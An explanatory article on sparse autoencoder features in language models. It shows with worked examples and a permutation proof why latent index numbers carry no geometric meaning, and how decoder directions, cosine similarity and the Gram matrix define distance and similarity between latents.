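# Sparse autoencoder features: why their index numbers have no geometry and how their directions supply one

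## What are a feature's index and direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity, called its activations, into thousands or millions of features that a person has some chance of interpreting. One feature, in a model from the AI company Anthropic, became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Every feature has an index, which is its number in the SAE's list, and a direction, which is an arrow in the space of the model's activations. The two are easy to confuse because papers tend to give a feature's index when discussing its direction.

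### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token position the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes to the stream by adding a vector. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the stream, so a large error in it does far more damage than an error of the same relative size in one layer's output.

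The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because you could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The 37th coordinate would hold something different, but the angle between any two vectors would be the same. This is a good reason to look for meaning in directions, which generally mix many coordinates.

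### From activation to code and back

An SAE takes one activation vector x, for instance the residual stream at one token after one layer, and does two things to it:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are vectors of learned constants (biases). The vector z is the code, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Ordinary autoencoders often compress the input into a much shorter code. In an SAE the code is usually longer than the input, but nearly all of its entries are zero. The intuition, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*, is that a body of text may touch on a huge number of concepts while any one sentence touches on few. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with codes 8 and 32 times as long as the model's activation vectors.

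The encoder first computes a raw score for each row of E, a vector of the same length as x, by taking the row's dot product with x and adding a bias. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (5, 3) · (0.8, 0.6) = 4 + 1.8 = 5.8. The function σ then turns most of the scores into zeros. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, TopK keeps the K largest scores and zeroes the rest, and JumpReLU zeroes any score below a threshold learned separately for each entry. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, partly because it lets the number of nonzero entries vary from token to token.

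The decoder step is simpler than the matrix notation makes it look. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the columns of D, and the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each active entry of the code adds its own vector, scaled by how active it is. Researchers call the full set of vectors, one per entry, the dictionary.

Suppose a toy SAE has two-dimensional activations, three entries in its code, a ReLU, and all biases set to zero. The input is x = (5, 3).

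| Index | Encoder row | Dot product with x | Activation after ReLU | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −4/3) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 5/3) | 5 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −5 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The code is (1, 5, 0), and the reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 3), which equals the input exactly. TopK with K = 1 would keep only the second entry, and the reconstruction would be (4, 3).

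Training sets all these numbers by pushing down a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic work with the Golden Gate Bridge example, used this one, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. In the toy case, the exact reconstruction has zero error and a penalty of 6λ, while the one-entry version has a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 5λ, so the sparser code has the lower total loss only if λ is greater than 1. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate, which would not make the code any sparser. TopK SAEs don't need the second term because K already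 fixes the sparsity.

Real SAEs are less tidy than the toy example. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries in their codes, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving at most 35% as error.

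### What the index points to

Position i in the code comes with a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder. Those two vectors, along with the activation zᵢ, make up one latent, and i is its index. (Some papers write their vectors the other way round, so that the encoder has columns and the decoder has rows. Nothing else changes.)

A latent is a unit inside the SAE. A feature is the property of the text, or of the model's processing, that someone takes the latent to stand for. Lieberum and colleagues kept the words apart for this reason. Much earlier work used "feature" for both, which often does no harm, but the distinction matters when the interpretation might be wrong. Training produces latents without descriptions. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers describe a latent by collecting texts on which zᵢ is high and texts on which it is low, then asking a language model what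 the high ones have in common. The answer is a guess about the latent, and a second attempt may produce a different one.

A label like "layer 12, feature 4,821" refers to entry 4,821 of the code in the SAE for layer 12, along with its encoder row and decoder column. The number carries no other information, because renumbering the latents consistently would leave everything the SAE computes unchanged.

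An index also identifies a latent only within a particular SAE. For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alone (the thirteenth layer, since they count from zero), Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, and released several versions at different sparsity levels. Each has a latent 4,821. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up latents, therefore files each one by model, SAE and index. Its page for latent 2821 of one 16,384-latent SAE at layer 12 carries the machine-written description "punctuation and formatting within the text". Neuronpedia also lists a second SAE of the same width at that layer, which has its own numbering and about 22 latents active on an average token, compared with about 82 in the first. Templeton and colleagues also include the SAE's size in their labels, so the Golden Gate Bridge latent, number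 31,164,353 in the 34-million-latent SAE, is 34M/31164353. Google's newer collection, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists four widths and three sparsity levels, so anyone citing a latent there has to give those as well.

An index may not identify a useful feature. In the 34-million-latent SAE, about 65% of latents never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

### Length and angle

Directions, unlike indices, can be close together or far apart, and the standard measure of this is cosine similarity. Divide the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

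cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the toy SAE, decoder columns 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Columns 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1.

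If the second column is stretched to (8, 6), its dot product with (1, 0) rises from 0.8 to 8, but the angle between them and its cosine stay the same, because the cosine divides out the column's new length of 10. Dividing a vector by its length, which turns (8, 6) back into (0.8, 0.6), is called unit normalisation. SAE researchers usually do this to decoder columns. Lieberum et al. reset every column to length 1 after each training step. He et al. normalised the columns once, after training, and multiplied each latent's encoder row and bias by its decoder column's original length so that the latent still contributed the same vector. Once a column has length 1, it specifies only a direction, and the activation alone sets the size of the latent's contribution.

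### Two directions per latent

Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream, which helps determine whether the latent fires, and the decoder vector as what the latent writes when it fires. At layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the decoder vector of latent 0 pushes the model towards tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

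A latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. In the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues, they start out the same because the encoder begins as a copy of the decoder, but nothing keeps them the same during training. The toy SAE shows why they drift apart. If latent 1 used its own decoder column, (1, 0), as its encoder row, it would score 5 on the input (5, 3) instead of the correct 1, because latent 2 also writes partly along (1, 0) and contributes the other 4. The encoder row (1, −4/3) removes latent 2's contribution because it is perpendicular to latent 2's decoder column. However, it is not aligned with latent 1's own decoder column, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.6.

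Measured values are fairly close to that. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the encoder and decoder vectors in an SAE he had trained, and gave the same explanation about interference. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 and finds that the two vectors agree better for latents that are more distinct from all the others, as expected if crowding is the cause. The alignment varies between SAEs, however, and Liu and Deng describe it as high in the Gemma 2 SAEs.

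"The direction" of a feature nearly always means its decoder direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) supports this usage, at least for finding redundant latents. Encoder vectors act as gates, and they must be roughly perpendicular to typical activations to keep their latents inactive most of the time. Similarity between two encoder vectors therefore doesn't reliably show whether their latents are redundant. Liu and Deng prefer to treat a feature as the pair of encoder and decoder vectors, and their results give good reason to. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they found many latents whose encoder vectors matched a recognisable cluster of input tokens, but almost no decoder vectors that matched a cluster of output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder vectors did. Someone who compared only decoder vectors with output tokens would have dismissed the early latents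 as meaningless.

### More features than dimensions

The toy SAE has three latents in a two-dimensional space, and real SAEs also have more latents than the space has dimensions. Researchers build them this way because of the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, almost perpendicular to the others. The directions can't all be exactly perpendicular, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. As a result, when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. If features are rare, few are active at once, so this interference stays small and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out much of it. One experiment in the paper trained a tiny network to compress five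 features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. Researchers dispute whether the same tradeoff between storing more features and limiting interference explains how directions are arranged in a full-sized language model.

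### Why anyone wants a geometry of features

A way to find related latents is useful in practice because there are so many of them. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues say that many of the latents probably overlap. Nobody will read 30 million descriptions, and going through the latents in numerical order would not bring related ones together.

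Neuronpedia's page for latent 2821 lets readers browse by index or by direction. The "Prev" and "Next" buttons step through the index, while the "Top Features by Cosine Similarity" list shows latents with similar directions. The list is the one to use for finding related latents or near-copies. Directions can also be used to map a whole dictionary. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) plots all 16,384 latents of one Gemma Scope SAE and groups them into clusters. A large share of the latents concern programming.

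Cosine similarity also takes little compute, because it needs only the SAE's weights. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it requires neither running text through the model nor intervening on it, though the paper is mostly about what the measure misses. Cosine similarity can compare latents from different SAEs, provided that their directions live in the same activation space. Index numbers can't be used for this, because latent 4,821 in one SAE and latent 4,821 in another share a number by accident. A researcher who wants to know whether two training runs found the same features has to compare something else. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats decoder directions as one candidate, alongside the inputs on which latents fire and the changes they cause in the model's output, and uses a chosen measure of similarity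 between latents to compare entire dictionaries.

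## Why does the index carry no geometry?

You can renumber an SAE's latents without changing anything it computes, so the gap between two index numbers can't tell you how the latents are related. Three directions in a plane are enough to see this:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.96, 0.28)

The directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ all have length 1. The index puts d₁ next to d₂ and two steps from d₃, but d₁ is perpendicular to d₂ and only about 16 degrees from d₃. We can swap two labels so that d₃ gets number 2 and d₂ gets number 3.

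| Pair | Cosine similarity | Index gap before the swap | Index gap after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| d₁ and d₃ | 0.96 | 2 | 1 |
| d₂ and d₃ | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

The near-duplicates d₁ and d₃ were as far apart as possible in the index, and now they are neighbours. The cosines are the same as before. Neither numbering is more correct, provided that the SAE works the same way under both.

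### The proof

Renumbering has to move everything that belongs to a latent together: its encoder row, its encoder bias and its decoder column. A permutation matrix P does the moving. It is a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column, and multiplying a vector by it shuffles the vector's entries. Its inverse P⁻¹ undoes the shuffle. In the notation used earlier, z = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dz + c, the renumbered SAE has

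E′ = PE, b′ = Pb, D′ = DP⁻¹, c′ = c

The decoder bias c stays put because it belongs to no latent. Now run the same input x through the renumbered SAE:

Scores: E′x + b′ = PEx + Pb = P(Ex + b)

Code: z′ = σ(P(Ex + b)) = Pσ(Ex + b) = Pz

Reconstruction: x̂′ = D′z′ + c = DP⁻¹Pz + c = Dz + c = x̂

The scores and the code come out shuffled, but the decoder undoes the shuffle, so the reconstruction and its error stay the same. The sparsity penalty λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ adds up the same products in a different order. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead penalised the number of active latents, which shuffling doesn't change either. Shuffling therefore leaves the total loss unchanged for every input.

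For example, an autoencoder with these three latents could have encoder rows equal to its decoder columns, zero biases and TopK with K = 1. The input (4.8, 1.4) then gets scores of 4.8, 1.4 and 5. TopK keeps only the third, so the code is (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is 5d₃ = (4.8, 1.4), which equals the input. After latents 2 and 3 are swapped, the scores are 4.8, 5 and 1.4, and the code is (0, 5, 0). The decoder column in position 2 is now d₃, so the reconstruction is still (4.8, 1.4).

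Hecht-Nielsen observed in 1990, before SAEs existed, that the order of the units in a network's intermediate layer is arbitrary, according to *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023). An SAE is a network with one such layer. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) applies the argument to SAEs and concludes that feature indices are "non-canonical without alignment". In theory, reordering the units leaves the output exactly the same, but on a computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When Sweeney relabelled the internal coordinates of seven whole models, their output scores changed by at most about 0.0001.

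Three latents can be numbered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and m latents in m! ways, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. For the 16,384-latent SAE on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page, m! has almost 62,000 digits. Google published one of these numberings, and any other would have worked equally well.

### Does it hold for every activation function?

The middle line of the proof assumes that applying σ before or after shuffling the scores gives the same result. ReLU applies the same rule to each score separately, so it satisfies this assumption.

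JumpReLU also treats scores separately, but each latent has its own threshold, which has to move with it when the latents are reordered. If the three latents have thresholds of 4.9, 6 and 3, the scores 4.8, 1.4 and 5 give the code (0, 0, 5) as before. If latents 2 and 3 are swapped but the thresholds stay where they were, the score of 5 is compared with a threshold of 6, so no latent fires and the reconstruction is (0, 0). Swapping the thresholds too restores the correct reconstruction. A real SAE stores the thresholds separately from the two weight matrices, so anyone who reorders its latents has to reorder the thresholds as well.

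In a TopK SAE, whether a latent stays active also depends on the other latents' scores. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, justify reordering latents by saying that each activation depends only on the latent's own weights and the input. That reasoning fits ReLU better than the TopK SAEs they used. Reordering is still valid for TopK, because it doesn't change which scores are the K largest.

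Renumbering the latents can change the reconstruction only when scores tie, and Sweeney adds a condition to the proof for this case. With K = 2, the input (1, 1) gives d₁ and d₂ a score of 1 each and d₃ a score of 1.24. d₃ takes one of the two places, and d₁ and d₂ tie for the other. If the software gives it to the lower-numbered latent, swapping the numbers of d₁ and d₂ changes the reconstruction from about (2.19, 0.35) to (1.19, 1.35). Exact ties between positive scores should be rare in real activations, and a tie-breaking rule that ignores index numbers would remove the problem.

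### The code can't be rotated

The residual stream's coordinates have no particular meaning because you can rotate the space, but the coordinates of an SAE's code do matter because rotating the scores changes what ReLU removes. For example, ReLU turns the scores (4, −3) into (4, 0). If you first rotate them by 90 degrees, you get (3, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (4, −3) with the negative score intact.

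Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the only invertible linear maps that can pass through ReLU in the way the proof requires are reorderings combined with positive rescalings. They also transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random reordering with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. As Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the usual practice of fixing an SAE's decoder columns at length 1 removes the rescaling. Only reordering remains, so the order of the code's axes is arbitrary, although each axis has a meaning because it belongs to one latent.

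### Why training doesn't sort the latents anyway

The order of the latents could be meaningful even if the loss doesn't depend on it, because the latents could start in a meaningful order and keep it through training.

The index usually carries no geometry because initialisation and training usually treat every latent the same way. McDougall and colleagues, for example, drew the initial decoder columns at random, copied them into the encoder, and gave every latent the same threshold (0.001) and the same bias (0). Their loss then treated the latents unequally. If a loss treats them equally, shuffling the starting latents and training on the same data would give the same final SAE in shuffled order, because the standard optimiser, Adam, updates every weight by the same rule. Every shuffled start is equally likely, so every order of the finished latents is too, and latents 100 and 101 are no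 more likely to be related than latents 100 and 9,000.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They generated synthetic data from 100 known directions, using some far more often than others, and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on it from ten random starts. They then matched each latent to a true direction and compared the latents' index order with the true directions' order by frequency. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs. Random orderings of 100 items would give a standard deviation of about 0.10. The experiment tested order by frequency, not by direction, so it covers only one of the ways an index could be informative.

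### The code's axes don't supply a geometry either

If the index is no use, a natural next step is to treat the code as a space and measure distances in it. Consider codes in which one latent has activation 1 and all the others are silent. For the three latents these are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtract any two and you get one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so the distance is

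√(1² + (−1)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

The codes for the perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ are exactly as far apart as the codes for the near-duplicates d₁ and d₃. With a million latents, the distance would still be the same for every pair. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the pairs either, because it is always 0.

Shuffling the entries of two codes in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged, so code distance, unlike index distance, doesn't depend on how the latents are numbered. But it contains no information about how one latent relates to another. Code distance can still be useful for comparing inputs, because two texts that activate many of the same latents will have similar codes. However, if one text activates only d₁ and another only d₃, their codes look unrelated even though the SAE reconstructs nearly the same vector for both. Decoding the codes before comparing them avoids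 this problem.

### Token IDs and word embeddings

Token IDs in language models work the same way. A tokenizer gives each token in the vocabulary an ID, and the model uses the ID to look up a row in a table of learned vectors called embeddings. Tokens with adjacent IDs, such as 5,000 and 5,001, need not have similar meanings. Any similarity in meaning shows up in the embeddings.

The parallel is mathematically exact. You can write a token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's ID and zeros elsewhere, and any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart. Multiplying one by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding. In the same way, multiplying a one-latent code by D picks out a decoder column:

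D(0, 0, 1) = d₃

You could also renumber the whole vocabulary, provided that you changed the tokenizer, the embedding table and the model's output layer to match.

Token IDs aren't always completely arbitrary, though. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, repeatedly merges frequent pairs of strings and usually numbers the results in the order it made them, so a low ID often belongs to a common string. But tokens with adjacent IDs need not be related in meaning.

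### A permutation test

Index distance and similarity may still appear to be linked in a particular SAE. Because of the symmetry, we can check this by comparing the published numbering with random ones. If the numbering is arbitrary, the published one should look like a random draw from all m! numberings.

1. Choose a score before looking at the data. A simple one is the average cosine similarity between latents with consecutive numbers.
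2. Compute it for the published numbering.
3. Shuffle the numbers among the latents, leave the directions alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the published numbering, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The three-latent example has only six possible numberings. Reversing a numbering doesn't change which latents are adjacent, so there are only three cases to check.

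| Order of the directions | Cosines between neighbours | Average |
|---|---|---|
| d₁, d₂, d₃ | 0 and 0.28 | 0.14 |
| d₂, d₁, d₃ | 0 and 0.96 | 0.48 |
| d₁, d₃, d₂ | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.62 |

The original order has the lowest possible score. Swapping labels 2 and 3 gives the highest, 0.62, without changing the SAE. Even that is weak evidence, because two of the six numberings reach 0.62. The p-value is therefore 1/3, the lowest possible with three latents. A real SAE has enough latents for the test to detect a slight tendency, so the size of the effect matters as well as the p-value.

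Shuffling latents rather than pairs is important because pairs that share a latent aren't independent. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and each latent appears in 16,383 of them. An ordinary correlation test that treated each pair as a separate observation would therefore greatly overstate the statistical significance.

The score also has to account for your having searched the list for a pattern. Suppose you scroll through a list of descriptions and notice that most of the latents from 4,800 to 4,850 are about programming. Programming latents are common in some SAEs, and a long list in random order will have some stretch of 51 with unusually many of them. The score should therefore be the highest count in any stretch of 51, recomputed over the whole list for every shuffle. If the original list's score is still unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, the next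 step is to find what ordered the latents, such as a sorting step or an unusual loss.

### Mistakes the symmetry rules out

It is probably easiest to go wrong with plots. A heat map of activations with latents in index order may show bright bands, and a line graph of some property against the index may show a bump, but renumbering the latents would move the bands and flatten the bump. Smoothing such a graph makes it more misleading, because it averages latents that merely happen to be stored next to each other. For the same reason, a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring entries, has no advantage on an unsorted code. If the order is random, however, the first 1,000 latents are as good a sample as any other 1,000.

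Latent i in one SAE generally doesn't correspond to latent i in another, even when the SAEs have learned the same things. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starts and found that latent 1,817 in one and latent 66 in another had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often". To find such pairs, they had to match the latents by direction.

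The three-direction example shows that comparing dictionaries by index number can be misleading. The position-by-position cosines between the original dictionary and its relabelled copy are 1, 0.28 and 0.28. They average 0.52, although both dictionaries contain the same directions. Averaging the two copies' weights by position also fails. Position 2 would get the midpoint of (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28), which is (0.48, 0.64), and no latent in either copy points in that direction.

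IDs also cause problems when they are used as quantities in a statistical model. The average of IDs 1 and 3 is 2, but the direction halfway between d₁ and d₃ is far from d₂. The same problem arises in predicting a property of a text from the ID of its most active latent. If the property is 1 for d₁ and d₃ and 0 for d₂, the values in the original order are 1, 0, 1, and the best straight line through them is flat, so the ID appears useless as a predictor. After the swap the values are 1, 1, 0, and the line slopes downwards. A decision tree that splits on "ID below 5,000" has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Giving each latent its own column avoids the false order, and using decoder directions as inputs also lets the model treat d₁ and d₃ alike.

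### Where the claim stops

The argument covers SAEs whose loss treats all latents alike and whose latents nobody sorted afterwards. Some SAEs fail one of these conditions on purpose. Peter and Søgaard used the symmetry to renumber latents from most to least important, which makes the index informative without changing the SAE's output. In Matryoshka SAEs, the loss also requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a set in which the most frequent concepts should be in latents 0 to 127 and the next most frequent in 128 to 511. McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, so the proof doesn't apply to their SAEs as a whole. The order is still arbitrary within a group of latents that the loss always includes or leaves out together. Even when an index reflects frequency or importance, that doesn't make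 it a guide to direction, since two equally common features can be perpendicular.

Comparing the same index number across two SAEs can also make sense if both started from the same point. McDougall and colleagues initialized their SAEs for instruction-tuned models from the finished SAEs for the corresponding pretrained models, which makes the two directly comparable. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helped other researchers who had reported success in matching latents between adjacent layers. A common start can make latent 4,821 in one SAE a reasonable first guess for the counterpart of latent 4,821 in another, but it doesn't make either of them more similar to latent 4,822.

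## How do directions define distance and similarity?

When decoder columns have length 1, the angle between two of them also fixes the distance between them. To see this, expand the squared length of the difference between two vectors u and v:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v)

If u and v both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(u, v). A latent's nearest neighbours are therefore in the same order whether you sort by cosine or by distance. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity to show that, for unit vectors, maximising cosine and minimising squared error have the same solution.

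| Cosine | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 |
| −1 | 180° | 2 |

Two directions with a high cosine can still differ substantially. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* mainly counts two latents as redundant if their decoder cosine is above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, the second direction is 0.7 times the first plus a perpendicular part of length 0.71, so the perpendicular part is slightly longer than the part along the first direction.

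Some software uses 1 minus the cosine as a distance, which breaks the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but going through the middle one takes two steps of 0.29, for a total of only about 0.59. The distance √(2 − 2cos) and the angle itself both obey the rule, so they are safer for algorithms that rely on it.

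### The table of all cosines

The Gram matrix, G = DᵀD, holds every pairwise comparison in one table. Dᵀ is the decoder matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, and the entry in row i and column j of G is the dot product dᵢ · dⱼ. For unit-length columns that is the cosine. The three directions from the renumbering example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28), give

| | d₁ | d₂ | d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
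| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| d₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| d₃ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 |

Renumbering the latents replaces D with DP⁻¹. A permutation matrix's inverse is also its transpose, so the new table is

(DP⁻¹)ᵀ(DP⁻¹) = PDᵀDP⁻¹ = PGP⁻¹

This is the old table with its rows and columns in a new order.

Rotating the activation space leaves the Gram matrix G = DᵀD unchanged. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so (QD)ᵀ(QD) = DᵀD. Conversely, two dictionaries with the same Gram matrix differ at most by a rotation or a reflection. G therefore fully describes how the directions lie relative to one another, but not how they are oriented relative to the axes.

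With 16,384 latents, the table has 268 million entries and takes up about a gigabyte at four bytes each. With a million latents it would take up about four terabytes, so it makes more sense to compute a block of rows at a time and keep only each latent's nearest neighbours.

### Distances between codes

The Gram matrix also solves the problem that all codes with one latent at activation 1 are √2 apart. Two codes z and z′ decode to Dz + c and Dz′ + c, the bias c cancels, and the distance between the reconstructions is

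‖D(z − z′)‖ = √((z − z′)ᵀG(z − z′))

For latents 1 and 3, z − z′ is (1, 0, −1), and the expression under the root is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.96 = 0.08, so the decoded distance is 0.28. For latents 1 and 2, it is √2, or 1.41, as before. If all the decoder directions were perpendicular, G would be the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the ordinary distance between codes. Using ordinary code distance therefore amounts to assuming that no two latents are related.

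Two different codes can also have a decoded distance of zero. The codes (0.96, 0.28, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have no active latent in common, but both decode to (0.96, 0.28). Every dictionary with more latents than dimensions has such pairs, although in some dictionaries they may need far more active latents than a trained SAE would produce. Decoded distance is the right measure for whether an SAE reconstructs two activations similarly, but it can't show whether the SAE uses the same latents for both.

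### How high is high?

A cosine of 0.1 between two random directions is unremarkable in a plane but would be surprising in a language model. To see how large a cosine chance typically produces, we can rotate the space so that one unit vector points along the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the cosine averages 0, its standard deviation is 1/√d.

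The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021. These cosines closely follow a bell curve, and the largest of 16,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. A latent's nearest neighbour among 16,000 random directions would therefore have a cosine of about 0.08 with it.

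| Model | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Nearest of 16,000 random neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

The highest cosine expected by chance rises slowly as more pairs are compared. In 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of a million random neighbours would have a cosine of about 0.10, and the closest pair in a random dictionary of 16,384 latents would have a cosine of about 0.12. A cosine of 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B is more than 14 standard deviations from zero, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. Two latents with that cosine still aren't alike in any useful sense, because their directions are 73 degrees apart.

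The average cosine in a dictionary is much less informative than the cosines between nearest neighbours. The Gram matrix of 16,384 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 16,384. The sum of its squared entries is smallest when those eigenvalues are all equal, so the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors is at least 0.0193. For random directions, it is 0.0208. Even a perfectly spread-out dictionary would look almost random by this measure, so finding that most latents are nearly perpendicular is no evidence that training separated them.

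The baseline also assumes that random directions could point anywhere. If the decoder directions mostly lie in 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between unrelated latents has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the nearest of 16,000 would have a similarity of nearly 0.4. A fairer baseline would use random vectors with the same spread along each direction as the real dictionary.

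### Encoder or decoder?

The same calculations work for encoder directions, but they can give different similarities. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found a mean cosine of 0.57 between latents' encoder and decoder directions, in an SAE trained on text embeddings of computer science abstracts rather than on a residual stream. Those embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so 0.57 is more than 20 standard deviations above the average for random directions. But it corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees, which is wide enough for two latents to have similar decoder vectors and dissimilar encoder vectors.

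The paper compares decoder vectors because they directly give each latent's contribution to the reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* adds an argument from training. If two latents have the same encoder row and bias, they always have the same activation z, and with decoder columns d₁ and d₂ they together contribute z(d₁ + d₂). A single latent with decoder column d₁ + d₂ could make the same contribution with half as many active entries, so the pressure for sparsity favours merging them. That pressure does not apply to two latents that write in the same direction but fire on different inputs, so this kind of redundancy can survive training, and it shows up only in the decoder.

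The argument is weaker for the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, which multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column. If d₁ and d₂ are identical, the merged column has length 2, so the penalty is 2z both before and after the merger. Merging reduces that penalty only if d₁ and d₂ differ, whereas with TopK it always frees a place for another latent.

The measurements mostly support comparing latents by their decoder vectors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that pairs with decoder cosines above 0.7 had an average encoder cosine of only 0.43 for the quarter of latents that accounted for the most activation, and 0.66 for the rest. In one SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21, so a search for redundant latents using encoder vectors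 would have missed them.

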